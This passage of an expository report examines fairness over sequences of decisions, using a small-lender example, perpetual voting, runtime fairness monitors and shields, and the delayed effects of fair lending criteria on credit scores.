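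McKerlie tested the first answer by imagining a society in which one group lives far better than another until the two change places, so that everyone's life as a whole goes equally well. Anyone who still objects to the arrangement must think that equality between whole lives isn't all that matters.

If the same eight people return to the small lender every month, its alternating rule creates a modest version of this society. Each person gets six loans a year, so people are perfectly equal when compared over whole years, but completely unequal when compared within any single month. Comparing them at corresponding stages of their time as customers can give either result, depending on how long a stage is. A's members got loans in their first month and B's didn't, but everyone got six loans in their first year.

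Whether compensation makes sense depends on whether fairness applies to whole lives or to each moment separately. If it applies to whole lives, a lender that wrongly refuses someone in January has a reason to put that person first in February. If it applies only to each moment, that priority is a second inequality and does nothing to repair the first. Neither view looks adequate alone, since the whole-life view permits inequality now as long as people trade places later, and the moment-by-moment view provides no reason to make amends. A norm can combine them by requiring equal totals over a year and limiting how far anyone may fall behind during it.

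All of this assumes that the same people apply again. The lending example fixes only the scores, so each month could bring eight new people who never reapply. Over a year, 96 people apply and 48 get loans, 24 in each group. The group record is the same as before. But over the six odd-numbered months, the lender refuses a total of six people in B with scores of 700, and none of them gets a loan later. The loans in even-numbered months go to other members of B.

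This isn't compensation in the sense that the whole-lives view supports, because a benefit to one person doesn't repair a loss to another. A defender of the rule would need to argue something else, for example that loans to some members of B help the rest, perhaps through jobs or family support, but that claim needs evidence. Another possible argument is that nobody knows in advance which month they will need a loan, so the calendar works as a lottery that gives everyone an even chance of applying in a good month. That argument fails once people learn the schedule, because they will then wait for a good month if they can, and those with urgent needs can't.

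An auditor who has only group totals can't distinguish the two versions of the rule. To check whether a lender compensates the people it refused, the auditor needs records that link each person's applications over time.

### People who keep losing votes

In repeated voting, the people who lose one decision usually take part in the next. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) describes friends who choose a restaurant together every week. If the most popular option always wins, a bare majority can choose the restaurant every week. Even a third of the group can do so if its members always agree and the others never agree with one another.

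Research on this problem is called "perpetual voting" or "temporal voting". *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) describes the aim as giving every part of the electorate a reasonable expectation that its preferences will prevail at some point. Borodin and Lueger mention two uses in AI. A system may have to merge the outputs of several language models over a series of decisions, and in "virtual democracy" trained models vote on people's behalf when there are too many votes for people to cast themselves. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, add that developing an AI system also involves repeated collective decisions, such as which data to collect and what to train the system to do.

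Suppose five friends eat together for ten weeks. Three always want pizza and two always want noodles. Three conditions, each stricter than the last, limit how badly the two may do:

- Justified representation guarantees a large enough group that agrees often enough at least one satisfying result.
- Proportional justified representation gives a group a share that reflects its size. If a fraction β of the voters agree on an option in ℓ rounds, at least ℓ · β of the results, rounded down, must please someone in the group. The noodle lovers are two fifths of the voters and agree in all ten weeks, so they are due four dinners.
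- Extended justified representation requires that at least one member of the group personally like that many results.

The proportional and extended conditions differ on whether a benefit to one member of a group counts for another. Suppose one noodle lover also likes curry and the other also likes salad. Two weeks of curry and two of salad satisfy the proportional condition, although each person enjoys only two dinners. The extended condition requires that one of them enjoy four dinners, but it guarantees the other only two, the share due to a group of one.

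*Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (2025) reports that some sequence of results always meets the extended condition, but finding it may require knowing the later votes. Borodin and Lueger cite a proof that no rule can guarantee the full condition while deciding round by round. The rule Perpetual Phragmén can guarantee the proportional condition while deciding this way.

A simpler approach is to give people more weight the less often they have won. For example, each friend's vote could count as 1/(past wins + 1). In the first week, pizza wins by 3 to 2. In the second, each pizza lover's vote counts as a half, so noodles win by 2 to 1.5. After five weeks, the group has had pizza three times and noodles twice. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, study how simple such rules can be while meeting basic requirements. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*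 (2025) reports that they found no rule of this type gives proportional results if it bases weights on losses instead of wins, even in the easy case where each person always wants the same single option.

The order of wins matters too. Six weeks of pizza followed by four of noodles gives the right totals, but leaves the noodle lovers with a "dry spell" of six losses in a row. A rule that must satisfy the proportional condition after every week prevents this. The noodle lovers are due one dinner by the third week, so their first dry spell lasts at most two weeks.

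Proportionality can lower a group's total satisfaction, and *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) defines and bounds this loss. Suppose five people share a meal each week for ten weeks, and three prefer pizza while two prefer noodles. Choosing pizza every week pleases three people each time, for a total of 30. Choosing pizza for six weeks and noodles for four gives 18 plus 8, or 26. The group loses 13% of its total satisfaction, but the two who prefer noodles aren't always overruled.

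Rules that compensate past losers also reward people for appearing to have lost. A pizza lover who expects pizza to win anyway can leave it off her ballot and keep the extra weight given to people who lost earlier votes. Researchers call this free-riding. Borodin and Lueger show that several known rules, including Perpetual Phragmén, prevent anyone from gaining in the current round by misreporting, but don't prevent a gain in later rounds. They also show that misreporting never helps under another rule, Serial Dictator. That rule can fall short of the proportional condition, but only by a fixed number of results, which matters less the longer the voting continues.

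## Checking and enforcing fairness while a system runs

A lender can test a decision rule before using it, but the decisions it ends up making will also depend on who applies and, if the rule is randomized, on chance. Norms about sequences of decisions therefore have to be checked while the system runs. A monitor is a program that observes decisions as the system makes them and estimates how fair they are. A shield also overrides some decisions to keep a fairness measure within bounds.

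### Fair chances, unequal records

Equal chances can still produce an unequal record of loans. Of the lottery rule's 70 possible draws, 36 give each group two loans, 32 give one group three loans and the other one, and two give one group all four.

These imbalances average out slowly. The gap between the groups' cumulative acceptance rates has a standard deviation of about 0.38/√t after t months, which is 11 percentage points after a year. If many lenders ran this lottery for a year, about a third would finish with a gap of more than ten points.

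Cano and colleagues model decisions as coin tosses, where heads can stand for granting a loan. A monitor can observe the outcomes but usually has to infer their probabilities.

A fairness measure can also use the expected average after some number of further tosses, given the tosses so far. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads eight times out of ten. Before the first toss, the expected share of heads after 20 tosses was 50%. Now it is 65%, because there are already eight heads and the next ten tosses are expected to add five. In the lottery too, an early imbalance becomes a smaller part of the record over time, but the rule does nothing to offset it.

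### When a breach shows

In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano and colleagues define a fairness target as a burn-in τ, a set S of values to tolerate along the way, and a smaller set L of values to reach in the end. For the lender, let M(t) = R_A(t) − R_B(t) be the gap between the groups' cumulative acceptance rates.

- Running fairness: M(t) is in S for every t ≥ τ.
- Limit fairness: M(t) converges to a value in L as t → ∞.

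A lender might tolerate a gap of up to ten percentage points in either direction from the ninth month on and require the gap to tend to zero. Then τ is 9, S runs from −0.1 to 0.1, and L contains only zero.

The burn-in depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose a norm requires an acceptance rate between 60% and 70%. After four candidates, the nearest possible rates are 50% and 75%, so no system could comply. The same problem occurs after seven candidates, but from the eighth onwards some whole number of acceptances always gives a rate within the range. The burn-in is also a value judgement. Cano and colleagues give the example of a college that waits two years before evaluating a new admissions scheme. The norm does not protect applicants during those two years.

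Running and limit fairness match safety and liveness properties in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves how programs behave. A safety property requires that something bad never happen, such as a car crashing. Any violation can be seen after a finite time, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, such as the car reaching its destination. A finite record can't show that it has failed, because the good thing may still happen.

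Running fairness is a safety property, which means that a violation cannot be undone later. A lottery lender with a gap of 17 points after twelve months has permanently broken the ten-point norm, even if the gap later vanishes. Limit fairness is a liveness property, so it can be met after any finite history. A lender that gave every loan to A for ten years could still satisfy it by lending at equal rates from then on.

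An auditor can also prove individual unfairness after a finite time, using only the treatment of two people. To prove a breach of running fairness, the auditor needs the complete record up to that moment, because including a few missing applicants might close the gap.

| Norm | What proves a breach | Can later decisions undo the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity condition | The treatment of two people | No |
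| Running fairness | The complete record up to one moment after the burn-in | No |
| Limit fairness | No finite record | A finite record never amounts to a breach |

An auditor who enforces only limit fairness can therefore never report a violation. Even a proof that the system will converge doesn't give the auditor a deadline to check against. If L is a small interval around zero and the gap converges to a value inside it, the gap eventually enters L and stays there. But when decisions involve chance, nobody can name in advance a date by which this is certain to have happened.

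### What a monitor can estimate

A monitor can track the acceptance rate so far by storing the current rate and the number of decisions. When the t-th decision, x_t, arrives (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal), it calculates

new rate = (x_t + (t − 1) · old rate)/t.

To compare two groups, the monitor needs four counters, one for applicants and one for loans in each group. Counting this way requires no assumptions about the system and involves no estimation error.

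No monitor can estimate the limit of a group's acceptance rate if the system may change in any way at all. Suppose a lender has refused every applicant from B so far. B's acceptance rate in the limit is 0 if the lender continues forever, but 1 if it accepts everyone from B from next month on. Because the record to date is the same in both cases, a monitor can't distinguish them. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues prove the general result with the same argument, using coins in place of applicants. The only interval certain to contain the limit runs from 0 to 1, which includes every possible rate.

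A monitor can do better with assumptions about how the system changes. The simplest assumption is that the chance of acceptance is fixed but unknown. The monitor then reports the rate so far with a margin of error, whose size depends on the kind of reliability its user needs. A pointwise sound monitor has, say, a 95% probability of being right at any given moment, while a uniformly sound monitor has a 95% probability of being right at all moments, including all future ones. The table applies Cano and colleagues' formulas to a single acceptance rate.

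| Decisions observed | Margin if right at each moment | Margin if right at all moments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±14 points | ±28 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |

The narrower margin is enough for an auditor who reads the monitor once, on a date fixed in advance, but it is a poor basis for an alarm that can go off at any time. Cano and colleagues point out that a pointwise sound monitor will almost surely be wrong at least once if it runs forever, so a fair lender would eventually be falsely accused. A developer who wants to rule this out with 95% probability needs a margin about twice as wide, and so detects real unfairness later.

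The assumption of a fixed chance can also fail badly. Suppose a lender rarely switches between two rules, one that gives B's applicants a 90% chance of acceptance and one that gives them 10%. If it spends equal time on each, B's acceptance rate tends to 50%. But during a long stretch under the first rule, a monitor that assumes a fixed chance would report a rate near 90% with high confidence.

To avoid this mistake, the monitor needs a bound on the system's mixing time, m, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering. For a single acceptance rate, Cano and colleagues' formula makes the pointwise margin 3√m times as wide. With a mixing time of 100 decisions, the margin is 30 times as wide, and the monitor needs 900 times as many decisions for the same precision. A lender that changes its rules once a year may never make enough decisions under one set of rules.

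In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) apply both kinds of monitor to a bank whose applicants belong to one of two groups and have a credit score from 1 to 4. The monitor that receives each applicant's group and score needs fewer assumptions and gives more accurate estimates. The one that receives only the group needs the mixing time and must also assume that the bank has been running long enough to settle into a stable pattern. Updating an estimate took less than a millisecond in their experiments. The monitors cover only group fairness and can only raise warnings.

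### Watching for unequal treatment of similar people

A monitor for individual fairness has to keep every decision, because the next applicant may resemble any earlier one, whereas a group monitor can discard each decision after counting it. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues built such individual-fairness monitors in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025). The monitor has two thresholds, one for how similar two people must be to be compared and one for how far their results may then differ. After each decision, it lists every earlier person who was similar enough to the new applicant but whose result differed too much. Gupta and colleagues call this list the witness set and suggest that human experts examine it.

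The simplest method compares each new applicant with every earlier one. After n decisions about people with d features, checking the next decision takes about d · n steps, so the work per decision keeps growing. Gupta and colleagues' tool, Clemont, organises past decisions to skip many of these comparisons. It took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision on models with over 350 million parameters and inputs of about 150,000 numbers each, far more than a loan application contains. Models trained to treat similar inputs alike produced fewer violations, but the monitors still found many.

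If a fixed rule that doesn't randomise triggers an alarm, the rule itself treats similar people differently. A rule can also do this without triggering an alarm, because the monitor only compares people who apply. None of the small lender's applicants scores between 600 and 700, so a monitor that compares people within 50 points of each other would never raise an alarm under the cutoff rule, even though the rule would treat applicants at 699 and 700 in opposite ways if they applied.

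When a rule randomises, the monitor compares the decisions people receive rather than their chances of receiving them. The lottery gives everyone the same chance, but in 68 of the 70 possible draws, two people with the same score receive different decisions, so the monitor almost always raises an alarm in the first month. The monitor also compares decisions made years apart, so a lender that improves its rule may trigger an alarm each time it accepts someone like a person it once refused. Gupta and Kamble's fairness-in-hindsight permits such improvements.

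### Shields with a hard bound

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) adds a program, called a shield, that can change the decisions. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the model's recommendation and a numerical penalty for overriding it, then issues the final decision. After a set number of decisions, the gap between the groups must not exceed a given bound, whatever sequence of applicants arrived. Among all shields that guarantee this, the paper's algorithm finds one with the lowest expected penalty from overrides.

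It works backwards from the end. Let v be the lowest expected cost still to come. After the last decision, v is 0 if the gap is within the bound and infinite if it isn't, because no payment can then repair the record. At every earlier point, the algorithm considers each possible next applicant and takes the cheaper of two options:

v(now) = Σ P(applicant) · min{v(after keeping the recommendation), v(after overriding it) + cost of override}.

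The sum runs over all combinations of group, recommendation and cost. An infinite v means that the bound could become impossible to meet, so the shield never makes a decision that leads to one.

Suppose the lender decides on four applicants in turn, with no limit on the number of loans. The first two, both from A, got loans. The next two will come from B, and the final gap must not exceed 50 percentage points, so at least one of them must get a loan. The model uses the cutoff of 700, which one in four of B's applicants reaches, and each override carries a penalty of 1.

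If the third applicant scores 600, the model recommends refusal. Overriding it would take one override, and no later one would be needed. If the shield keeps the refusal, the fourth applicant must get a loan, which requires an override only if that person also scores 600, so the expected number of overrides is 0.75. The shield therefore keeps the refusal. If the fourth applicant also scores 600, the shield overrides the model and grants the loan.

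Longer sequences have too many possible records to list. With 100 decisions and a fixed override cost, there are about 10⁹⁰. But the gap depends only on the four counters, so the algorithm can treat all records with the same counts as one. This leaves at most about 100 million combinations, and the computation took about a second.

Cano and colleagues tested these shields on income, COMPAS, German credit and bank marketing data, with five ways of training the model and bounds from 5 to 20 percentage points. Without a shield, the models broke the bound in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, but they never broke it with one. This confirms a guarantee that was already proved mathematically, so the loss of accuracy is more informative. With a bound of 10 points on the German credit data and gender as the protected attribute, enforcing demographic parity reduced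 accuracy by at most 1.4%, while enforcing equal opportunity reduced it by 52% to 54%. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano's doctoral thesis, reports that enforcing equal opportunity with a bound of 20 points still reduced accuracy by 25% to 27%.

The difference probably arises because an equal opportunity shield has to decide before anyone knows who will repay, yet must meet the bound however the repayments turn out. Guarding against unlikely cases can force strange decisions under demographic parity too. Suppose the bound is below two percentage points and the sequence has 50 decisions. If the first 49 applicants all come from A, the shield must accept all of them or refuse all of them, in case the last one comes from B. B's acceptance rate would then be either 0% or 100%, and A's would have to match.

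### Why a fair period does not guarantee a fair total

If a lender runs for years and restarts the same shield every period, its approval rates for two groups can be equal in each period but unequal overall, as the earlier example of two unequal months showed. In an extreme example from Cano and colleagues, one person from A and 49 from B apply in the first period, and all are refused. In the second, 49 from A and one from B apply, and all get loans. The gap between the groups' approval rates is zero in each period, but over both periods A's rate is 98% and B's is 2%.

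They prove that restarting the shield is safe if equal numbers from the two groups apply in every period, as they do at the small lender. A difference of one person can already break the guarantee. Suppose nine people apply per period and the bound is ten points:

| | Loans in A | Loans in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 10 points |
| Second period | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 10 points |
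| Both together | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 11 points |

Cano and colleagues offer two alternatives. One keeps each group's acceptance rate within a fixed band in every period, such as 45% to 55%. Each group's overall rate then also falls within the band, so the overall gap between groups can't exceed ten points. With a band this wide, the guarantee requires at least ten applicants from each group per period. The other, the dynamic shield, recalculates its plan at the start of each period from the whole record.

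They ran all three for ten periods of 50 decisions, and measured how often fairness held:

| Shield | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted each period | 95.7% | 100% |
| Fixed band | 83.1% | 56.4% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% |

The fixed band did worst, although its guarantee is stronger than the restarted shield's. That guarantee depends on a condition on the number of applicants, which held in only 43.8% of cases for demographic parity and 4.1% for equal opportunity. *Towards Responsible AI* explains that once a period can no longer meet the condition, the shield "gives up" and passes on the model's recommendations until the next period begins. The dynamic shield can also give up, and its condition held in only about half the equal opportunity cases, so its perfect score there was only partly guaranteed.

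### Overrides that grow with the imbalance

A shield with a hard bound may do nothing for a long time and then override the system's decisions completely. In the earlier advertising example, each company's share of placements must stay between 40% and 60%. Suppose company A has had 40 of the first 100 placements. If the platform picks company B next, A's share falls below 40%, so a simple shield gives the placement to A. As long as the platform favours B, the shield satisfies running fairness, but A's share stays close to 40% instead of moving towards 50%.

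The energy shields of Cano and colleagues instead override decisions with some probability, which an energy function sets for each possible state of the record. This probability is zero at a chosen balance point and never decreases as the record moves away from it. The shield can override only decisions that would push the record further from the balance point. With the function 4 · (share − 0.5)², for example, the shield overrides such a decision 4% of the time when A's share is 60%, 25% of the time when it is 75%, and always when it is 100%.

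The share usually settles away from the balance point. Suppose the platform picks A 65% of the time. The shield pulls the share towards 50% while the platform pulls it towards 65%. With this function, the two effects cancel at about 61.5%, which is outside the tolerated range. To bring the share to 50%, the developer has to choose a function that still overrides 23% of A's placements at 50%, which requires a balance point below 50%.

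Cano and colleagues prove that the long-run share of overridden decisions equals the gap between the system's own rate and the rate the shield produces. Here the gap is 65% minus 50%, so the shield overrides 15 in every 100 decisions for as long as the platform stays biased. If the platform is already fair, overrides become rarer over time.

For running fairness, Cano and colleagues prove that the probability of being outside the tolerated range at time t falls exponentially. With a range of 40% to 60% and a limiting rate of 50%, that probability is at most 2 · exp(−t/3200). This bound is uninformative until about 2,200 decisions, because it exceeds 1, and it drops below 5% only after about 11,800. They call it conservative and calculate the early probabilities exactly by computer. The theorem as stated assumes that the system's own rate lies within the tolerated range, so it doesn't cover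 a platform that picks A 65% of the time. For systems that biased, the evidence on running fairness comes from simulations.

The proof of convergence assumes that the system's own rate is constant, although the shield can estimate that rate while running. If the rate keeps changing, no shield of this kind can guarantee convergence to one value, but it can still guarantee a range. With the function above, A's share will stay between 25% and 75% in the long run, however the platform behaves.

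For two groups, the same method works on the gap between their acceptance rates. When group A has the higher rate, the shield may change an approval in A to a refusal or a refusal in B to an approval. Cano and colleagues compared this energy shield with their earlier shields on the income, COMPAS and German credit data, with 500 people in each test. All the shields allowed a gap of at most 15 points, and the energy shield also aimed for a long-run gap within 7.5 points. The table shows averages over 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and training method.

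| | Energy shield | Restarted shield | Dynamic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after a third of the run | 4.3 points | 4.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Gap at the end | 2.6 points | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Decisions overridden | 24.7 | 23.5 | 5.9 |

The energy shield ended with the smallest gap, but it overrode four times as many decisions as the dynamic shield. The comparison also somewhat favours the energy shield, because the older shields had a looser target. When Cano and colleagues gave the older shields a stricter target, in a simpler simulation with one acceptance rate, those shields met it by intervening more often than the energy shield. In one of the 18 combinations, the energy shield ended with a gap of 9.5 points, which exceeded its limit target. Limit fairness is a liveness property, so no result from a test of 500 people, including this one, can count as a failure.

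### Who bears the override

A shield corrects an imbalance by changing the decision about whoever arrives next, who did nothing to cause it. In the example of four applicants, the third and fourth both belong to B and score 600. The shield leaves the third without a loan and gives one to the fourth, because only a loan to the fourth can still bring the gap within the bound. The two differ only in when they applied, so Gupta and colleagues' monitor, if it ran alongside this shield, would flag the shield's own decision.

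Randomising the overrides doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the small lender's applicants arrive one at a time, equally often from each group, and the model, using the cutoff of 700, accepts 75% of A and 25% of B. To bring the long-run gap to zero, an energy shield has to override one third of A's approvals and one third of B's refusals. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 50%, and every applicant has the same chance as under the equal-rate rule.

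By overriding a quarter of all decisions, the shield turns a rule that treats equal scores equally into one with a gap of 33 percentage points between applicants with equal scores. As the earlier comparison of rules showed, this kind of gap comes from demographic parity rather than the shield. But the shield does make decisions depend on when applicants arrive. Until the gap settles, an applicant from A with a score of 700 is certain to get a loan if she arrives when B is well ahead, but may be refused if she arrives when A is ahead.

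*Fairness Shields*, by Cano and colleagues, offers part of an answer. The cost of an override can depend on the model's confidence, so that reversing a clear case has a higher cost than reversing a borderline one. Overrides would then fall mostly on people whose cases were close. But the experiments used constant costs, which only discourage a high number of overrides. The shield also can't check whether it has just treated a similar person differently, because it receives none of the applicant's other features, which Cano and colleagues describe as irrelevant for shielding. Confidence-based costs would not prevent such differences either, since two identical borderline applicants can still arrive at different moments and be treated differently.

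Neither paper addresses what is owed to a person when the shield overrides the model's decision about them. The limitations discussion in *Towards Responsible AI* covers the conditions on applicant numbers, feedback effects and unlikely sequences, but not individual fairness. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano and colleagues call the ethical considerations "minimal" because the work is largely theoretical and uses standard datasets. That is reasonable for the experiments, but a lender that installed the shield would owe an explanation to an applicant whom the model approved and the shield refused.

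The choice of shield also affects how the burden is spread. The dynamic shield overrode decisions for about 6 people in 500, each with certainty, while the energy shield did so for about 25, each by chance. Under a norm about results, the dynamic shield is better because it changes fewer people's decisions. Under a norm about chances, the energy shield may be better, since a small probability of an override spread over many people creates smaller differences between similar applicants than a certain override of a few. According to the thesis, dynamic shields cause most of their accuracy loss in the early periods, so early applicants are more likely to bear the errors.

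Cano and colleagues also suggest using the shield to correct a model's recommendation before a human expert makes the final decision. The expert could then look at features the shield does not use and notice that a similar applicant got a different answer last week. But the shield's guarantee would cover only the recommendations, so an expert who departs from them can bring back the gap between the groups.

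## When fair decisions change the people they are about

A shield can equalise two groups' acceptance rates without recording how the loans affect the borrowers. Someone who repays usually becomes a better credit risk, and someone who defaults becomes a worse one. A rule that gives a disadvantaged group more loans can therefore leave that group with lower credit scores than before.

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues worked out when this happens. Their model covers a single round, in which the lender chooses a policy, borrowers repay or default, and scores change.

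### One round of lending

For each group, the model uses four functions of the credit score x:

- π(x) is the share of the group with that score.
- τ(x) is the policy, the chance that a member with that score gets a loan.
- u(x) is the lender's expected profit from a loan at that score.
- Δ(x) is the expected change in the borrower's score.

The lender picks the most profitable policy, either freely or subject to demographic parity or equal opportunity. The average change in a group's score is then

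Δμ = Σ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x),

where the sum runs over all scores. People who don't get a loan contribute nothing to it, because Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average.

In their experiment, a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default removes 150. In one version, the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Suppose the small lender also earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, and that applicants repay with the probabilities used earlier.

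| Score | Chance of repayment | Lender's expected profit | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 90% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 600 | 50% | −1.5 | −37.5 |

A lender breaks even on a loan if the chance of repayment is 80%, but the borrower's score rises on average if that chance is above 67%. Lending to people between these two figures would raise their scores on average but lose the lender money.

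### The outcome curve

Without the limit of four loans, the lender can lend to any share of group B, starting with the highest scores. The outcome curve plots the change in B's average score against that share. It starts at zero and rises to 13.1 points when the quarter of B at 700 have loans. Every further loan goes to someone at 600 and lowers the average, so the curve is back at zero when 60% of B have loans and reaches −15 when everyone does. As long as Δ(x) rises with the score, the curve cannot rise again after its peak, because each further loan goes to someone with the same score or a lower one.

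Liu and colleagues name the regions of this curve. A policy causes improvement if the group's average score rises, stagnation if it stays the same, and active harm if it falls. It causes relative harm if the average ends up lower than it would under a lender that cared only about profit, and relative improvement if it ends up higher. A group can therefore suffer relative harm while its average score rises.

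In the lending example, a lender that cares only about profit lends to exactly the quarter of B at the peak, so any other rate would be worse for B. This result depends on the example having just two scores. Suppose one of B's three applicants at 600 instead has a score of 650 and a 75% chance of repaying. On average, a loan would raise this person's score by 19 points but cost the lender 0.25, so a lender that cares only about profit refuses it.

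| Share of B with loans | Change in B's average score | Compared with profit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (profit alone) | +13.1 | |
| 50% | +17.8 | relative improvement |
| 75% | +8.4 | relative harm |
| 100% | −0.9 | relative and active harm |

A fairness criterion that makes the lender lend to half of group B would help the group, but one that makes it lend to three quarters would leave the group worse off than having no criterion.

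### What the two criteria do to group B

With the original scores, one in four applicants in B and three in four in A are at 700. The table shows the most profitable policy under each criterion for these scores, assuming that 90% of all applicants belong to A.

| Lender's aim | Loans in A | Loans in B | Change in A's average | Change in B's average | Profit per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
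| Profit alone | 75% | 25% | +39.4 | +13.1 | 35.0 |
| Profit with equal rates | 75% | 75% | +39.4 | −5.6 | 27.5 |
| Profit with equal opportunity | 75% | 81% | +39.4 | −8.0 | 26.6 |

Both criteria turn a gain for B into a loss. The lender could equalise the rates by cutting A's rate to 25%, but 90 of every 100 applicants are from A, so it would give up 45 loans worth 0.5 each, a total of 22.5. Raising B's rate to 75% adds only five loans that lose 1.5 each, a total of 7.5. So the lender lends more to B, and the new borrowers are people at 600.

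Equal opportunity requires the lender to go further still. The lender already lends to 84% of A's future repayers, so it must reach the same share in B, where most future repayers have a score of 600. It can't tell them from the people at that score who will default, so it has to lend to three quarters of everyone there.

The result depends on the sizes of the groups. If A made up less than three quarters of all applicants, the lender would instead equalise the rates by cutting A's loans to 25%, without giving B any more loans. B's average would rise by 13.1 points, as it does under profit alone, and A's gain would shrink from 39.4 points to 13.1.

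Under the equal-rate policy, two thirds of B's applicants at 600 get a loan and none of A's do. In this model, a loan at 600 lowers the borrower's score by 37.5 points on average, so the refused applicants in A do better on that measure, even though someone from A might call the policy favouritism towards B.

But the equal-rate policy, which lowers B's average score, also raises the scores of more than twice as many of its members as the profit-only policy does. Of every 100 people in B, on average 47.5 repay and gain 75 points under the equal-rate policy, while 27.5 default and lose 150. Under the profit-only policy, 22.5 gain and 2.5 lose. Whether the equal-rate policy is worse for B depends on how much weight a default should carry, and the model weights gains and losses by points. Liu and colleagues list variance and individual outcomes as topics for later work.

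### When the criteria help and when they harm

The general results in the paper follow the same logic.

Liu and colleagues prove that a lender that cares only about profit never lowers either group's average score, provided that every loan with a positive expected profit also has a positive expected effect on the borrower's score. The example meets this condition because a loan needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even for the lender, but only 67% to leave the borrower's expected score unchanged. They consider the condition natural, since a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. The condition can fail if the lender recovers most of its money after a default. If the small lender lost 0.5 instead of 4, even loans at a score of 600 would be profitable, so it would lend to everyone and B's average would fall by 15 points.

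Demographic parity and equal opportunity come with no such guarantee. Either can produce improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the scores and on the relative size of the groups:

- Demographic parity causes active harm if the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of applicants and would lose points on average if the lender served it at the rate that is most profitable for the other group. This is what happens to B above.
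- Equal opportunity can cause active harm in a similar way.
- Both can also bring relative improvement, if the lender would otherwise stop short of the peak of the outcome curve and the groups' sizes fall within a certain range. In the version with an applicant at 650, demographic parity leads the lender to serve half of each group, and so to reach the peak, if A makes up between one third and three quarters of applicants.

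Neither criterion is always safer than the other. Liu and colleagues identify one setting that favours equal opportunity. In this setting, B's scores have the same distribution as A's but shifted downwards, the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone above B's average would raise B's scores. Equal opportunity then raises B's average whenever demographic parity does, and for some group sizes it raises B's average while demographic parity lowers it. The small lender's applicants don't fit this pattern, which is why equal opportunity can do more damage there.

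Equal opportunity can also do harm by making the lender too cautious. If scores vary widely within the disadvantaged group, a lender may already reach a larger share of its future repayers than of the other group's, even though it accepts a smaller share of its members overall. Suppose half of group A score 700 and half score 600, while 40% of group B score 700 and 60% score 500, a score at which only one in ten would repay. A lender that only maximises profit reaches 64% of A's future repayers and 86% of B's. If A makes up 90% of applicants, the most profitable way to equalise these shares is to cut lending in B from 40% of the group to 30%, which reduces B's average score gain from 21 points to about 16. Demographic parity can't have this effect, because it never makes the lender accept fewer people from the group with the lower acceptance rate.

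These results assume that scores are accurate. If the lender systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group, it lends to too few people in that group, and a criterion that raises the group's lending rate is more likely to help. Suppose two of B's three applicants at 600 are as likely to repay as anyone at 700, perhaps because past discrimination lowered their scores. The lender doesn't know this, so its most profitable equal-rate policy is still to lend to three quarters of B. But the policy now raises B's average score by 24.4 points instead of lowering it by 5.6. People can therefore disagree about whether demographic parity harms a group because they disagree about whether the group's scores are accurate.

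Liu and colleagues also suggest replacing the fairness criteria with the direct aim of raising the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible without giving up more than a set amount of profit. In the version with an applicant at 650, the lender would lend to half of group B and give up about 0.6 in profit per 100 applicants. The solution doesn't depend on how the other group fares, so it would leave a gap between the groups' acceptance rates. The approach also works only if the lender can predict how loans change scores.

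### The credit scores of 2003

To see which of these cases is realistic, Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They compared white non-Hispanic people with black people and set the two groups at 82% and 18% of the population. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers estimated the chance of repayment separately for each group, although their theory assumes that the score alone determines it.

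When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity led the lender to lend so much that the black group's average score fell. Equal opportunity and lending for profit alone both raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, neither fairness criterion caused active harm. At that ratio, a lender needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so without a fairness criterion it refuses many people who would gain from a loan.

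The scores and repayment rates in this experiment are real, but the lending is simulated, and the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 are assumptions. The result depends on them. In the small lender's case, the equal-rate policy would raise B's average if a default lowered a score by less than about 130 points.

Valdrighi and colleagues use the same data to ask whether a fairer policy can also be better for the lender. They apply the same policy to the population a second time, after scores have changed. For example, the small lender just breaks even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. If she repays and her chance rises to 90%, the next loan has an expected profit of 0.5. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Accepting her is therefore worth 0.4 in expected future profit, which the lender overlooks if it judges policies only on past data.

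They prove a general version for what they call Rawlsian fairness, which aims to reduce the burden on the worse-off group and never lowers either group's acceptance rate. Suppose that accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point makes them less costly to the lender, on average, than refusing them would. Then giving fairness little or no weight is a mistake, because some fairer policy does at least as well for both the lender and fairness after deployment, and better for one of them. If fairness instead means closing the gap between the groups, which can involve fewer loans to the better-off group, the result also requires that the lender gain more on one group than it loses on the other, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the advantaged one.

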